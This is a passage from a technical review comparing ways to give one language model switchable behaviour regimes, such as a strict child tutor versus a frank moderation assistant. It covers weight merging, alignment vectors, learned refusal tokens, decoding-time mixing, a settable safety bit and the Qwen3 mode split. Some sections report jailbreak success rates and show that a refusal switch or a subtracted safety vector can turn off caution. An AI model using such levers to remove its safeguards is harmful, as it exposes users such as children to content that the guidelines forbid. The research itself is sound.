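The method can also vary the strength of the KL penalty, β, during training, and a larger β mixes in more of the reference model's parameters. The company can then change β after training too.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on summarisation, using T5 models with 60 million to 3 billion parameters. One reward favoured short, accurate summaries, and others favoured fuller ones. They compared the method with averaged specialists and with a model that received the reward weights in its prompt. Two versions of the method, one that copied every parameter and one that copied only the attention layers, largely dominated the averaged specialists and produced more widely spread results than the prompted model. With Gemini as judge, the attention version's win rate was 16.5 percentage points above the prompted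 model's and 9.5 points above the averaged specialists'. A version that copied only the final layer did much worse.

The two research groups disagree about whether weights in the prompt are enough. Wang and colleagues found that the prompted model needed about 60,000 training steps to become steerable, while their own needed 10,000. Model size may explain part of the difference in results, because the prompted T5 gave nearly the same trade-off at every setting with 60 million parameters but a much wider range with 770 million. Gupta and colleagues also used a different training algorithm and did not include Conditional Language Policy among their baselines. They object that averaging parameters for every query takes a lot of computation, but this matters little to the company, which could average them once for each product and keep the three results.

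### Choosing the weights to train on

A model trained on randomly drawn objective weights can still fail to follow them. When Gupta and colleagues drew mostly extreme weights on the helpfulness and harmlessness task, the model could be helpful or harmless but couldn't balance the two. On the summarisation task, drawing mostly balanced weights produced a model that gave nearly the same trade-off whatever weights it was given. The best way to draw weights therefore depended on the task.

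In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) change how often each weighting of the objectives is sampled during training. Their method, MAESTRO, states the weights in the prompt, for example "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". It regularly checks the model's weighted rewards across settings, then samples more often from the settings where those rewards are lowest. Chakraborty and colleagues took a similar approach with groups of labellers, but MAESTRO gives the model the weights and doesn't have to find one policy for everyone.

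Lee and colleagues report the best Pareto front on most of their tasks, which had up to three objectives. Training took 8.95 GPU hours, less than half as long as the fastest baseline and a tenth as long as training a model for each weighting. They also report that their method matches or beats methods that keep several models, which strengthens the case for putting the weights in the prompt.

### What a weight leaves out

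With all of these methods, the developer must choose the objectives before training. If the company later wants the teachers' assistant to be better at citing sources, no combination of helpfulness and harmlessness weights will express that. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) partly addresses this with a reward model that takes its objective from examples in its input. Changing the mix of examples shifted its scores smoothly between favouring answers and favouring refusals. However, the developer would still have to use the new scores to train the assistant or filter its responses.

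The objectives also have to mean the same thing in every regime. The frank reply got 0.9 for helpfulness, but that score reflects a moderator's view, and the cautious reply may help a ten-year-old more. Changing the weights can't correct a helpfulness score that was wrong for the child.

A weight also can't forbid anything, because it only sets how much gain in one objective makes up for a loss in another. At 80% harmlessness and 20% helpfulness, a four-point gain in helpfulness makes up for a one-point loss in harmlessness. The tutor's ban on printing slurs is supposed to hold however helpful breaking it would be, so it belongs in a written rule or a filter. Gupta and colleagues concede that weights can "guide the outcomes but not guarantee them". When a user asked how to get a job as a bank teller with a fake identity, their model advised against it and listed the risks, even at a helpfulness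 weight of 0.8. They present this as a good balance, and it probably is for that request, but a moderator who had raised the helpfulness weight to get a direct answer would see it as a failure.

### Equal steps in weight, unequal steps in behaviour

With a KL penalty, the policy changes continuously with the weight instead of jumping at a single value, but it changes faster at some weights than at others. The table shows the optimal policy for the three replies at β = 0.1, assuming the reference model makes them equally likely.

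| Weight on helpfulness | Frank | Compromise | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | under 1% | 3% | 97% |
| 0.2 | 2% | 7% | 91% |
| 0.4 | 10% | 16% | 74% |
| 0.6 | 38% | 23% | 38% |
| 0.8 | 74% | 16% | 10% |
| 1 | 91% | 7% | 2% |

Moving the weight from 0 to 0.2 barely changes the frank reply's share, but moving it from 0.6 to 0.8 nearly doubles it. At β = 0.01, the policy would switch from giving the cautious reply more than 99.9% of the time at a weight of 0.5 to giving the frank one more than 99.9% of the time at 0.7. Gupta et al. and Wang et al. both used a penalty of about that strength. Their smooth fronts don't rule out such jumps, because the fronts are averages over many prompts, and each prompt may switch at a different weight.

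For some pairs of objectives, the weight hardly matters. Tsoi and Dönmez examined seven pairs and counted how often the better answer on one objective was the worse answer on the other. This happened in only 3% of comparisons for helpfulness and correctness, but in 77% for helpfulness and brevity. MODPO improved both helpfulness and correctness at every weight, while changing the weight between helpfulness and brevity produced a clear trade-off. The company could count these conflicts in its own comparisons before building anything adjustable.

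That count predicted the outcome well when people had rated the answers, but not when GPT-4 had. In the GPT-4 data, objectives that usually agreed seemed to conflict after training, since no weight improved both. Much of this apparent conflict came from repetitive output. Some models wrote answers of up to about 970 words, almost all of them repetitive. When Tsoi and Dönmez blocked repetition, the answers became about half as long and both scores rose. A plotted trade-off can therefore partly reflect repetitive answers. Each result comes from a single training run.

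Writing the weights into an ordinary model's prompt gives less even control than training a model to follow them. *MATO* (2026) shifted the balance between helpfulness and humour in steps of 0.2. Methods with dedicated training produced smooth, well-spread Pareto fronts. Prompting a model without that training gave higher scores overall, but the front was poorly spread.

Larger models don't necessarily solve this. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) prompted several finished models, including Claude-4, to express particular values more or less strongly. Claude-4 and Phi-4 changed little, especially when the prompt asked for less of a value, and some values moved much further than others. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) found that control weakened as the requested behaviour became more specific, although it tested single traits rather than trade-offs. Neither study trained its models to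 read weights, so the methods above might do better at that scale. Either way, the company should test the teachers' assistant at several weights on real requests and choose one based on the answers, because a weight halfway between the tutor's and the moderators' may behave almost exactly like one of them.

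## Selecting a regime through merged weights, learned tokens, decoding or hidden states

Training several regimes into one checkpoint mixes them with everything else in the weights. If the company drops its moderation product, engineers can't simply delete the moderators' rules from the checkpoint, and adding a fourth product means another training run that might change how the tutor behaves. Engineers can instead leave the main model unchanged and store each regime in a separate part that they can attach, remove or mix with others. The model returns to its default regime when nothing is attached, so a team can withdraw a faulty regime in minutes.

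The component that selects a regime can act on the weights before the model runs, on the input, on the next-token probabilities or on the hidden states. All of these methods need some training first. Most also need more access to the model than a company gets through an API that only accepts and returns text.

### Adding and averaging weights

Let θ_0 stand for all the weights of the main model, and θ_1 for the same weights after training on the tutor's comparisons. The difference θ_1 − θ_0 is everything that training changed, and engineers can add back as much of it as they like:

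θ(λ) = θ_0 + λ(θ_1 − θ_0)

The merged model is the main model at λ = 0 and the tutor at λ = 1. At λ = 0.5, every weight lies halfway between the two. Engineers do the addition once, before the model starts, so the merged model runs at ordinary speed.

An adapter can store such a difference compactly. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a common kind, replaces the full difference for each weight matrix with the product of two thin matrices. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a LoRA adapter of rank 8 stores about 66,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The company could train one adapter for the tutor and another for the moderators, then attach whichever it needs at full strength, without averaging. The main doubt is whether a small adapter can hold a whole regime, since CoSA's model followed its written configurations much less well when the researchers trained only adapters.

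*Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) started from one LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters and used reinforcement learning to train a separate adapter for each reward. It then averaged the adapters in different proportions. For news summaries, one reward favoured completeness and the other factual accuracy.

They compared the results with multi-objective RLHF's separate runs by measuring the area between each Pareto front and an ideal point (smaller is better). On news summaries, the area was 0.367 for averaging and 0.340 for the separate runs. Averaging did slightly better on summaries of Reddit posts, with an area of 1.176 compared with 1.186. Two training runs therefore gave nearly the same range of trade-offs as many separate runs.

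This is a little surprising, because a network's output isn't a linear function of its weights. Take a toy network that multiplies its input by one weight and then by another. The weights (1, 1) return the input unchanged, and so do (−1, −1), but their average is (0, 0), which always returns zero. Now take two copies of (1, 1), and train one to (1.2, 1) and the other to (1, 1.2). Each multiplies its input by 1.2, and their average, (1.1, 1.1), multiplies it by 1.21. Averaging works here because both copies started from the same weights and didn't move far.

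Rame and colleagues give the same two conditions for real networks. Averaging fails for networks trained separately from scratch, and their theoretical argument applies only when the weights stay close together. Even under these conditions, they only hypothesize that an averaged model scores at least as well on each reward as the average of the specialists' scores, though their experiments support this. For example, if one specialist scores 0.8 for completeness and the other 0.4, an equal merge should score at least 0.6.

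Their text experiments were also easier than the company's problem. The rewards were different ways of measuring a good summary or a good answer, whereas the tutor's and moderators' guidelines rank answers A and B in opposite orders. An experiment on locating objects in pictures is more similar, because training for small objects made the model worse at large ones. An equal average of specialists for small, medium and large objects performed only as well as the model they started from. If the tutor's and moderators' adapters change the weights in opposite directions, their average might likewise be close to the main model.

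### Alignment vectors

In *MEAV*, Shahriar, Qi and colleagues control how expert a model's answers are using the difference θ_1 − θ_0, which they call an alignment vector. They had Claude 3 Sonnet write about 38,000 questions on medicine, finance and law, each with an expert answer, a generic answer and a reply that avoids the question. For each field, they trained Mistral-7B-Instruct with a variant of DPO to prefer expert answers to generic ones and generic ones to avoidance. They then subtracted the original weights from the trained weights to get one vector per field.

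To test a setting of λ, they checked which of the three prewritten answers the model considered most probable, averaged over its tokens. These are the results for medical questions:

| Setting | Expert | Generic | Avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.5 | 95% | 0% | 5% |
| λ = 0 (main model) | 75% | 25% | 0% |
| λ = −0.7 | 26% | 44% | 30% |
| λ = −1.2 | 3% | 13% | 84% |
| Prompt asking for a generic answer | 69% | 31% | 0% |
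| Prompt asking for avoidance | 60% | 25% | 15% |

One vector moved the model in both directions, and subtracting it worked much better than asking for avoidance in the prompt. The middle setting worked less well, since the model favoured the generic answer for fewer than half the questions. GPT-4 classified the answers the model wrote as avoidant 75% of the time with the vector subtracted and 30% of the time with the prompt. All the GPT-4 figures are multiples of 5%, so the sample may have been as small as 20 answers per setting.

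The medical vector contained little that was specific to medicine. At λ = 0.5, it raised the expert share from 81% to 100% for financial questions and from 78% to 100% for legal ones. At λ = −1.2, it made avoidance the most common result in both fields. It had apparently captured a general tendency to give detailed answers. A vector trained to keep slurs out of the answers of the company's tutor might therefore also make its history lessons vaguer.

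Shahriar and colleagues tried to counteract this by adding all three vectors at once, each with its own coefficient. Three levels in three fields make 27 combinations, and a search over 9,261 sets of coefficients achieved 22 of those combinations. The criterion was lenient, since a combination counted if the intended level was the most common one in every field. With coefficients of −1, −1 and 0.6, the model favoured avoidance for 46% of medical and 42% of financial questions, and an expert answer for 78% of legal ones. A model trained directly on that combination scored 98% or more in all three fields.

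The method also saves less compute than its reported speedup suggests. Shahriar and colleagues call it 12 times faster, comparing about 155 GPU hours for the search with 1,944 to train all 27 combinations directly, but this leaves out the three runs that produced the vectors. If each of those runs took 72 GPU hours, the paper's figure for one training job, the total would be about 371, making the method roughly five times faster than training every combination. A company that wanted only one combination could train it directly in 72 GPU hours.

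Subtracting a regime's vector doesn't reliably produce the opposite regime either. In a separate experiment, adding a safety vector made the model favour the safe answer in 93% of cases, up from 53%. Subtracting it had erratic effects and never made the model consistently unsafe. So the company can't count on getting a moderation assistant by subtracting the tutor vector.

### Learned tokens over a frozen model

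Merging changes the model's weights, but a learned token changes only its input. In MOSAIC, Peng and colleagues train a small set of input embeddings for each forbidden topic. These are vectors that don't correspond to any word, and the server places them in front of the user's message. For Llama 3.1 8B, five vectors contain about 20,500 numbers, while the LoRA adapter they trained for comparison contains 33.6 million.

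Their topics were addiction, alcohol, betting, horror and sex. They chose requests that mainstream models answer by default but that a product for minors might have to refuse. During training, the optimiser changes only the new vectors, and the examples are of two kinds:

- If the request belongs to a topic that is switched on, the model learns to give a stock refusal.
- If it doesn't, the model learns to answer normally, and a KL penalty discourages any change from the probabilities it gives when the vectors are absent.

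The penalty uses the frozen model as its reference, so it needs no further human labels. It also gives feedback on every token of an acceptable answer. Adding more harmless examples helped much less once there were as many of them as refusals.

A company will usually want several topics active at once, but vectors trained separately combine badly. When Peng and colleagues removed joint training, the refusal rate on forbidden requests fell to around 50% with two active topics and 33% with three. This is roughly what would happen if only one topic worked at a time, and they report that one set of vectors can dominate the others.

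They solve this by training on combinations of topics. Five topics can combine in 31 ways, and each extra topic roughly doubles that number. To keep the dataset from growing as fast as the number of combinations, they fix the amount of training data for each number of active topics and divide it among the combinations of that size. The vectors for alcohol are therefore trained to work alone, with those for betting, and with those for both betting and horror.

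The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B, with GPT-5 classifying each reply as a refusal or not. Under a good method, the model refuses nearly all forbidden requests and very few permitted ones.

| Method | Forbidden refused, 1 topic | Permitted refused, 1 topic | Forbidden refused, 4 topics | Permitted refused, 4 topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in the prompt | 76.7% | 10.2% | 44.5% | 13.9% |
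| Fine-tuned adapter | 99.4% | 7.3% | 98.9% | 6.1% |
| MOSAIC, 2 vectors per topic | 99.8% | 7.1% | 100.0% | 5.9% |
| MOSAIC, 5 vectors per topic | 99.8% | 4.3% | 100.0% | 1.8% |

Written rules became much less reliable as their number grew. The adapter refused forbidden requests almost as well as MOSAIC, so the main benefits of the learned vectors are fewer needless refusals and easier changes. One test started with two topics and added a third while keeping the existing vectors fixed. The refusal rate on forbidden requests fell from 99.8% to 99.4%, and the rate of needless refusals from 4.3% to 2.1%. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, stayed within a tenth of a point of the original model's.

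The five vectors add little computation at inference because they take up only five positions in the input, compared with about a hundred per topic for the written rules. However, the server must be able to insert embeddings directly, which an ordinary text interface doesn't allow.

This is a good result for the tutor's list of forbidden topics, though it comes from models of 3 and 8 billion parameters and the researchers' own test set of 600 requests. It is less relevant to how the tutor should discuss a slur, because every regime in the experiment made the model stricter and the only new behaviour was a stock refusal, whereas answer A has to explain the message without repeating the word. The same training could in principle use answer A or B as its target. It is still unknown whether a few vectors can make a cautious model as frank as the moderators need.

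### Mixing probabilities at each token

Decoding is the step where a system picks the next token using the model's probabilities. Suppose the reference model gives two tokens even odds, and the tutor's training changes their probabilities to 90% and 10%, multiplying the odds by 9. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) weakens or strengthens that change by raising the factor of 9 to a power, λ. When λ is 0.5, the odds are the square root of 9, or 3 to 1, so the probabilities are 75% and 25%. When λ is 2, the odds are 81 to 1, so the probabilities are about 99% and 1%.

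For whole answers, the formula is

π_λ(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · (π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))^λ / Z_λ(x)

where Z_λ(x) again makes the probabilities add up to one. The power works because the optimal policy multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/β). Raising that factor to the power λ gives exp(λr/β), which is the optimum for a KL penalty of β/λ. Double strength is therefore equivalent to retraining with half the penalty. In the earlier calculation, the labelled tutor chose answer A 90% of the time at β = 1. Setting λ to 10 raises the odds from 9 to 1 to about 3.5 billion to 1, exactly the result of training at β = 0.1.

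Z_λ(x) is as impractical to compute as Z(x) was, so Liu and colleagues apply the formula one token at a time:

1. Run the reference model and the trained model on the text so far.
2. Take each model's logits, the raw scores that it converts into probabilities.
3. Add λ times the trained model's logits to (1 − λ) times the reference model's.
4. Convert the result into probabilities, pick a token and repeat.

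Adjusting alignment strength token by token only approximates retraining. Suppose a reply can open with "Please" or "This". "Please" always leads to advice to ask an adult, while "This" leads either to a careful explanation or to one that prints the slur. In the reference model, the two openings are equally likely, and so are the two explanations after "This". Training doesn't change the odds of the openings, but it makes the careful explanation 90% likely after "This". Retraining at double strength would raise the share of replies opening with "This" to 62%, because the reply that training favoured most begins that way. Doubling the strength token by token leaves each opening at 50%, because training didn't change the odds at that step. Even a small difference at the first token can change the rest of the reply.

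Liu and colleagues tested the approximation by training a summarisation model at β = 0.1, then changing λ to simulate six penalties between 0.2 and 0.01. They also trained models at those penalties and had PaLM 2 compare the summaries of 1,000 Reddit posts. The simulated and retrained models generally performed similarly, even when λ was above 1. In both cases, a weaker penalty than the original gave better summaries.

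In one example, λ changed how safely the chat model Zephyr 7B responded to a user who asked how to make a fake credit card. At λ = 0, the model gave instructions. At one sixth, it disapproved of crime but still offered an overview. At 1, it advised against the idea and warned of the legal consequences, and at 10, its warnings began to lose coherence. The company could therefore make the tutor less cautious by lowering λ, but the lowest setting is just the reference model, which may be frank without following the moderators' guidelines. Very high settings, such as the λ of 10 that had looked promising, can make the text less coherent.

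Running two models roughly doubles the time and memory needed for each answer. Liu and colleagues suggest using the method to find a good setting and then retraining once at the matching penalty. Averaging the weights of the two models also avoids the extra time and memory, but it performed worse in their tests. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) instead trains a model to reproduce the mixed probabilities. This requires another training run but produces an ordinary checkpoint with the chosen strength built in.

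### Mixing several trained models

The same algebra covers several regimes. Suppose separate models have each been through training on one reward, with the same reference model and the same β. If the weights w_k add up to one, the reference model cancels and the best policy for the weighted sum of rewards is

π_w(y|x) = π_1(y|x)^w_1 · π_2(y|x)^w_2 · … / Z_w(x)

This is the basis of multi-objective decoding, which mixes the trained models' logits at each token. Liu and colleagues also extend their formula to several rewards. The company would need a trained model for each objective but could choose how to weight the objectives after training. It would have to run every model for every token, so three objectives would take about three times as much compute as one.

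Multiplying probabilities favours answers that are reasonably likely under all the models. Suppose the tutor model gives the cautious reply a probability of 60%, the compromise 35% and the frank reply 5%, while the moderators' model gives the same figures in the opposite order. With equal weights, the mixture chooses the compromise half the time, more often than either model does alone. That might suit the teachers' assistant, although the frank reply would still appear a quarter of the time. If there were only two possible answers and the models favoured opposite ones by 9 to 1, the mixture would choose each half the time.

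The token-by-token shortcut is also risky here because two models can agree on an opening and then disagree about what should follow. A reply could begin with the tutor's reassurance and end with the word the child wasn't supposed to see, and checking the first few tokens wouldn't catch this.

In an image-captioning experiment, Rame and colleagues found that combining two models' predictions gave better results than averaging their weights, but required twice as much compute at inference. They think weight averaging works because it approximates combining the predictions when the models' weights are close. A company could therefore compare a merged model with the combined predictions before replacing two running models with one.

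### An explicit safety bit

The remaining approach works on the model's hidden states. In *Safe Transformer*, Feng, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) inserted a small module halfway through the layers of Llama 3.2 1B Instruct. The module reads the prompt's hidden states and passes a single bit to the upper layers, along with a short code for other information. The model helps if the bit is 1 and refuses if it is 0. An engineer can read the bit to see how the model classified the request, or set it by hand.

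In the first stage of training, the module learns to classify 36,000 prompts as safe or unsafe while the rest of the model stays frozen. In the second, the upper layers learn to answer or refuse according to the bit. Each of 9,000 harmless prompts appears once with a helpful answer and the bit set to 1, and once with a refusal and the bit set to 0. As with Gallego's reversed pairs, the model can predict the right answer only by using the selector, here the bit.

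XSTest, the set of safe and unsafe prompts that Si and colleagues also used, separates the switch from the classifier:

| Setting | Answered safe prompts | Refused unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94.8% | 42.0% |
| Bit set to 1 | 95.2% | 39.0% |
| Bit set to 0 | 0.0% | 100% |
| Bit chosen by the model | about 32% | 99.5% |

The bit works almost perfectly as a switch, but the module is far too cautious when it classifies requests. It blocked a question about killing a Python process, the same kind of mistake that users had found in Llama 2. Feng and colleagues attribute this caution to narrow training data and note that XSTest is designed to provoke such mistakes.

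The abstract also understates the attack success rate, giving it as 0–0.7%. The average across the three benchmarks was about 2.2%, compared with 24.1% for the original model. On one benchmark, attacks that add text to the end of the prompt succeeded about a fifth of the time. That is lower than the original model's 29.6% but higher than the 5.8% achieved by ordinary fine-tuning on helpful answers.

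The bit controls whether the model refuses, which is a much simpler behaviour than the tutor's regime. With the bit set to 0, the model would refuse to help a child with fractions. The company would have to train on pairs like A and B instead, so that the bit switches between two useful answers. Feng and colleagues suggest similar uses, such as switching between formal and casual writing, but didn't test them.

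The module also lowered the model's score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, from 36.1% to 24.0%. Fine-tuning the original model on the same helpful answers, without the module, lowered it only to 33.6%, so the changes to the architecture probably caused most of the loss. Feng and colleagues tested the switch only at 1 billion parameters. Engineers can flip the bit with no overhead, but installing the switch takes training and full access to the model's internals, and removing the regime altogether means going back to the original checkpoint. The switch is therefore less separable than an adapter or a learned token.

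### Small changes to existing hidden states

A lighter method changes a few hidden states and leaves the weights unchanged. In *Direct Hidden-State Alignment*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026; not the CoSA team) first identify which parts of the model help or hinder a chosen behaviour. Each attention head gathers information from earlier tokens and adds its output to a shared set of hidden states. Setting one head's output to zero and measuring the effect on the preferred answer shows whether that head helped or hindered it.

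They then pick a small number of heads with large, consistent effects and learn an adjustment for each:

h′ = h + α · g(h)

Here h is the head's output, g(h) is the learned adjustment and α sets its strength. In the simplest version g(h) is a fixed vector. Training uses preference pairs and a loss much like DPO's, with the uncontrolled model as the reference. The adjustments contain between 256 and 16,384 numbers in total. Engineers can apply them while the model reads the prompt and, optionally, while it writes.

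ConFiQA tests a model with passages that contradict what it learned in training, and the preferred answer follows the passage. A passage might say that Kering owns Arsenal football club. Another test asks a model to summarise Reddit posts and measures how often a judge prefers its summary to a human one.

| Method | ConFiQA: contains the supported answer | ConFiQA: exact answer | Summaries, GPT-J 6B | Summaries, LION 8B |
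|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 59.4% | 3.7% | 44.4% | 71.4% |
| DPO | 88.9% | 44.0% | 62.1% | 84.7% |
| Adjustments, prompt only | 82.5% | 64.7% | 52.8% | 82.8% |
| Adjustments, throughout | 81.9% | 0.0% | 61.7% | 79.1% |

The ConFiQA columns are for Llama 3 8B. The adjustments recovered much of DPO's improvement with very few trained parameters, but timing had a large effect. With the hidden states adjusted throughout, the model mentioned the right answer about as often but never gave it without additional text. Adjusting throughout worked better for summaries with GPT-J, so the company would have to test both timings on each regime. The comparison with DPO is loose because Zhang and colleagues used published DPO models and didn't match the training data or computing time.

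Searching for useful heads worked better than picking them at random, though an older selection method sometimes did better still. On ConFiQA with Llama 3 8B, the heads found by the search scored 78.6%, three random selections scored between 62.5% and 66.1%, and the older method scored 85.6%. With Qwen2.5 14B, the new method scored 83.5% and the older one 75.2%.

The measurements also suggest that preference training does not completely erase behaviour. DPO changed the balance between competing parts of the model, but 11 of Llama's 32 attention layers still worked against the preferred answer on average.

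None of these tests involved a safety regime, and each set of adjustments served one preference. The company could train one set for the tutor and another for the moderators, then load the right one for each request. Loading both sets for the teachers is much riskier, because adjustments to the same heads might interfere with each other, as MOSAIC's separately trained vectors did. The software that runs the model must also be able to edit hidden states during each answer, which again rules out most rented models.

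### Keeping a selector when the main model changes

Companies replace their models often, so a separate regime is more useful if it still works on the new model. Shahriar and colleagues added vectors from their original Mistral model to a version that had since been through safety training, and the medical vector still worked without undoing that training. As its coefficient went from −1 to 1, the share of expert answers rose by 81 percentage points, while the safety score varied by no more than 11. Such transfer works only between models with the same architecture and number of parameters, so it would help with a minor update but not with a move to a larger model.

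Zhang and colleagues found something similar with their hidden-state adjustments. They trained the adjustments on a model before DPO, attached them to the same model after DPO and reset only their strength. GPT-J's summaries then won 68.6% of comparisons, compared with 62.1% for DPO alone and 64.0% for adjustments trained directly on the DPO model. Results on ConFiQA were mixed, so a company should treat the old adjustments as a starting point and retest them.

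Learned tokens are harder to move to a larger model because their vectors must match the size of the model's embeddings. Peng and colleagues had to train separate sets for their two Llama models. Decoding avoids this problem because it combines probabilities over the vocabulary, regardless of how many weights each model has. Liu and colleagues describe related methods that measure how fine-tuning changed a small model's output and apply the same change to a larger one. If the two models share a vocabulary, the company could fine-tune a small model once and use it to steer each new main model, but would have to keep running the small model's tuned and untuned versions alongside the large one.

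## The case for a separate checkpoint per role

An adapter or a learned token keeps a regime separate from the main model's weights, but every role still shares those weights. The company's remaining option is to give each role its own weights. It copies a base model, trains one copy on the tutor's comparisons and another on the moderators', and uses each checkpoint in its own product.

The case for training a separate model for each role is mostly practical. Each team chooses its own data, reward, β and stopping point. Each dataset affects only its own model, so it no longer matters that the tutor's labellers supplied 70% of the comparisons. Each model also has its own tests, so the company can release the tutor even if the moderation assistant fails. The tutor has no moderation regime that a child could call up with a prompt or token. Nobody trained the tutor to print the slur, although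 a jailbreak might still draw it out because the base model learned it in pretraining.

### How Qwen3 split in two

Alibaba's Qwen team tried both a single checkpoint and separate ones within three months. Qwen's two modes differ in how much the model reasons, not in what it may say, but the team faced much the same decision as the company.

Qwen released Qwen3 on 29 April 2025 with a thinking mode and a non-thinking mode in each checkpoint. By default, the model wrote out its reasoning before answering. Developers could turn this off with a software setting. Users could switch modes by typing a short command, and the model followed the most recent one.

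On 21 July, Qwen updated its largest model, with 235 billion parameters, to a version that only answers directly. A version that always reasons before answering followed four days later, and similar pairs with 30 billion and 4 billion parameters were out by 6 August. In the blog post *Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507*, Willison (2025) called the split "a reversal from Qwen 3 in April". Nebius (2025), a cloud provider that offers the models, quotes the Qwen team as saying it would train the two kinds separately "so we can get the best quality possible". Qwen's documentation also cites community requests and further research as reasons for the split.

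Qwen reported large improvements in both versions, but the split can't explain all of them. The July models also had three more months of development, covered more obscure knowledge and handled longer inputs.

Junyang Lin, who worked on Qwen3, gives a fuller explanation in *From 'Reasoning' Thinking to 'Agentic' Thinking* (2026). He wrote it as an independent researcher, after announcing in March 2026 that he was stepping down, according to the website gmagazine. At the start of 2025, he writes, many people on the team wanted a single system that would adjust how long it reasoned to suit each request, and Qwen3 was their attempt to build one. Its training had four stages, including one called "thinking mode fusion", which came after the model had learned to reason at length.

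Lin thinks the hard part was the data. A good non-thinking model is brief, follows the requested format and responds quickly, often on repetitive business tasks such as labelling or extracting information. A good thinking model spends many tokens on a difficult problem and explores several approaches. Lin says these behaviours "pull against each other". If their data is mixed carelessly, the thinking becomes bloated and indecisive, and the direct answers become less reliable and more expensive to produce. He concedes that the team "did not get everything right" in balancing the merge against the quality and variety of its data.

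Many commercial customers wanted only the fast mode, to process large batches of requests cheaply, so the merged model offered them little. Separate models also let each team concentrate on its own data and training problems.

Lin's account suggests that a role label may not solve the company's problem, although it did in the earlier calculation. Qwen3 had such a label, since every request was in one of two modes, yet Lin still describes the two behaviours as interfering. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) likewise reports that some of Qwen3-8B's thinking behaviour leaks into the non-thinking mode. However, Lin gives no measurements, and his diagnosis leaves open whether better data would have fixed the merged model.

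### The return to merged models

Other developers were moving the opposite way. As Lin recounts, Anthropic introduced Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a hybrid that could answer normally or think at length, and let developers limit the thinking. Anthropic argued that reasoning should be an integrated ability rather than a separate model. Zhipu's GLM-4.5 also combined the two modes. DeepSeek started with a dedicated reasoning model, R1, but switched to a hybrid with V3.1. Alibaba Cloud's developer guide *Deep thinking*, last updated in December 2025, lists V3.1 and V3.2 as hybrids and R1 as thinking-only.

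The same guide shows that Alibaba never fully adopted the split. Alibaba's July models with published weights had one mode each, but its paid Qwen-Plus and Qwen-Flash services kept a switch for turning thinking on and off. One Qwen-Flash version with the switch dates from 28 July 2025, in the middle of the separate releases. Alibaba may still have used separate checkpoints behind the switch, because a server can send the two settings to different models without the customer knowing.

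Qwen has since gone back to merging. TestingCatalog's *qwen3 max thinking debuts with focus on hard math code* reports that the January 2026 version of Qwen3-Max combined both modes in one model. Qwen's *Thinking*, another developer guide, lists Qwen3.5 as a hybrid that thinks by default. Qwen3.6 is better evidence because its weights are public. SGLang, a project that makes software for running models, says that thinking in Qwen3.6 is on by default but can be turned off. FriendliAI's *Qwen3.6 Highlights* recommends different sampling settings for the model's two modes. The weights of Alibaba's newest flagship, Qwen4-Max, aren't public. It came out on 16 November 2026 and also thinks by default, with three levels of effort, according to TecAdmin's *Qwen4-Max Released*.

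The explanations for these changes do little to show whether separating or integrating the modes works better. In July 2025, separating them was supposed to give the best quality. Vercel's *Qwen 3 Max Thinking* credits integrating them in the January 2026 model with a "comprehensive and substantial improvement" in performance. Both models also differed from their predecessors in other ways. If data was the main obstacle, as Lin believes, Qwen may simply have become better at preparing it.

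Lin still thinks the unified system was the right idea, provided the model offers a smooth range of effort and doesn't behave like two personalities stitched together. A smooth range makes sense for reasoning, where a medium amount of thought is often useful, but an intermediate policy on slurs would help neither the child nor the moderator. Mistakes are also much less serious in Qwen's case. If thinking leaks into a direct answer, the customer pays for some extra tokens, but if the moderators' regime leaks into the tutor, a child sees a slur. The company therefore has a stronger reason than Qwen did to keep its roles apart.

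### One model playing several agents

Developers face a similar choice when several AI agents work together, for example when one writes solutions and another checks them. They can train a single model to play every role or give each role its own weights. According to *Stronger-MAS* (2025), a single shared model was the most common choice, though researchers had begun to try specialised ones.

In *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*, Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared using one adapter for all roles with using one per type of role on mathematics and programming problems. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters by reinforcement learning. In one of their three workflows, three agents answer a problem independently and a fourth picks or combines their answers. With the smallest model, both arrangements solved about 28% of the mathematics problems. With the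 largest, separate adapters solved about 68% and the shared one 59%. Across all the experiments, separate adapters learned faster in nearly every comparison and reached a higher peak in most.

Much of the shared adapter's disadvantage may come from how training weights tokens. Zeng and colleagues averaged the loss over the tokens in each output, so every output had the same total weight whatever its length. If a verdict has 100 tokens and a solution has 4,000, each verdict token counts 40 times as much as a solution token. The agents that wrote verdicts therefore had a large influence on the shared weights, and the agents that solved problems learned slowly. When they corrected for length in one run, the shared adapter learned almost as fast as the separate ones and peaked at about the same accuracy. The company could run into the same problem if the tutor gives short answers and the moderation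 assistant writes long analyses.

In several runs, the accuracy of the separate adapters peaked and then fell, mainly because the adapter shared by the parallel agents received several updates in each training step and began to drift. Combining those updates delayed the decline. The corrected shared adapter also declined, so some of the extra speed seems to come with less stability. Zeng and colleagues ran each setup only once, so the small differences are unreliable.

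*Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) found a similar pattern with a larger model, Qwen3-8B, in a system where one agent searches for information and another writes the answer. A shared adapter was slightly ahead early in training, perhaps because each role benefited from what the other learned. Dedicated adapters then overtook it and kept increasing their lead, so a company that compared the two in a short training run could choose the wrong one. Zeng and colleagues note, however, that the better arrangement in *Stronger-MAS* depended on the task and the size of the model.

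These results give separation a moderate advantage, but the experiments differ from the company's situation. Their agents cooperate towards a shared goal, whereas the tutor's and moderators' labellers reward opposite answers. The experiments also use separate adapters on one frozen model, so they don't show that each role needs a whole checkpoint.

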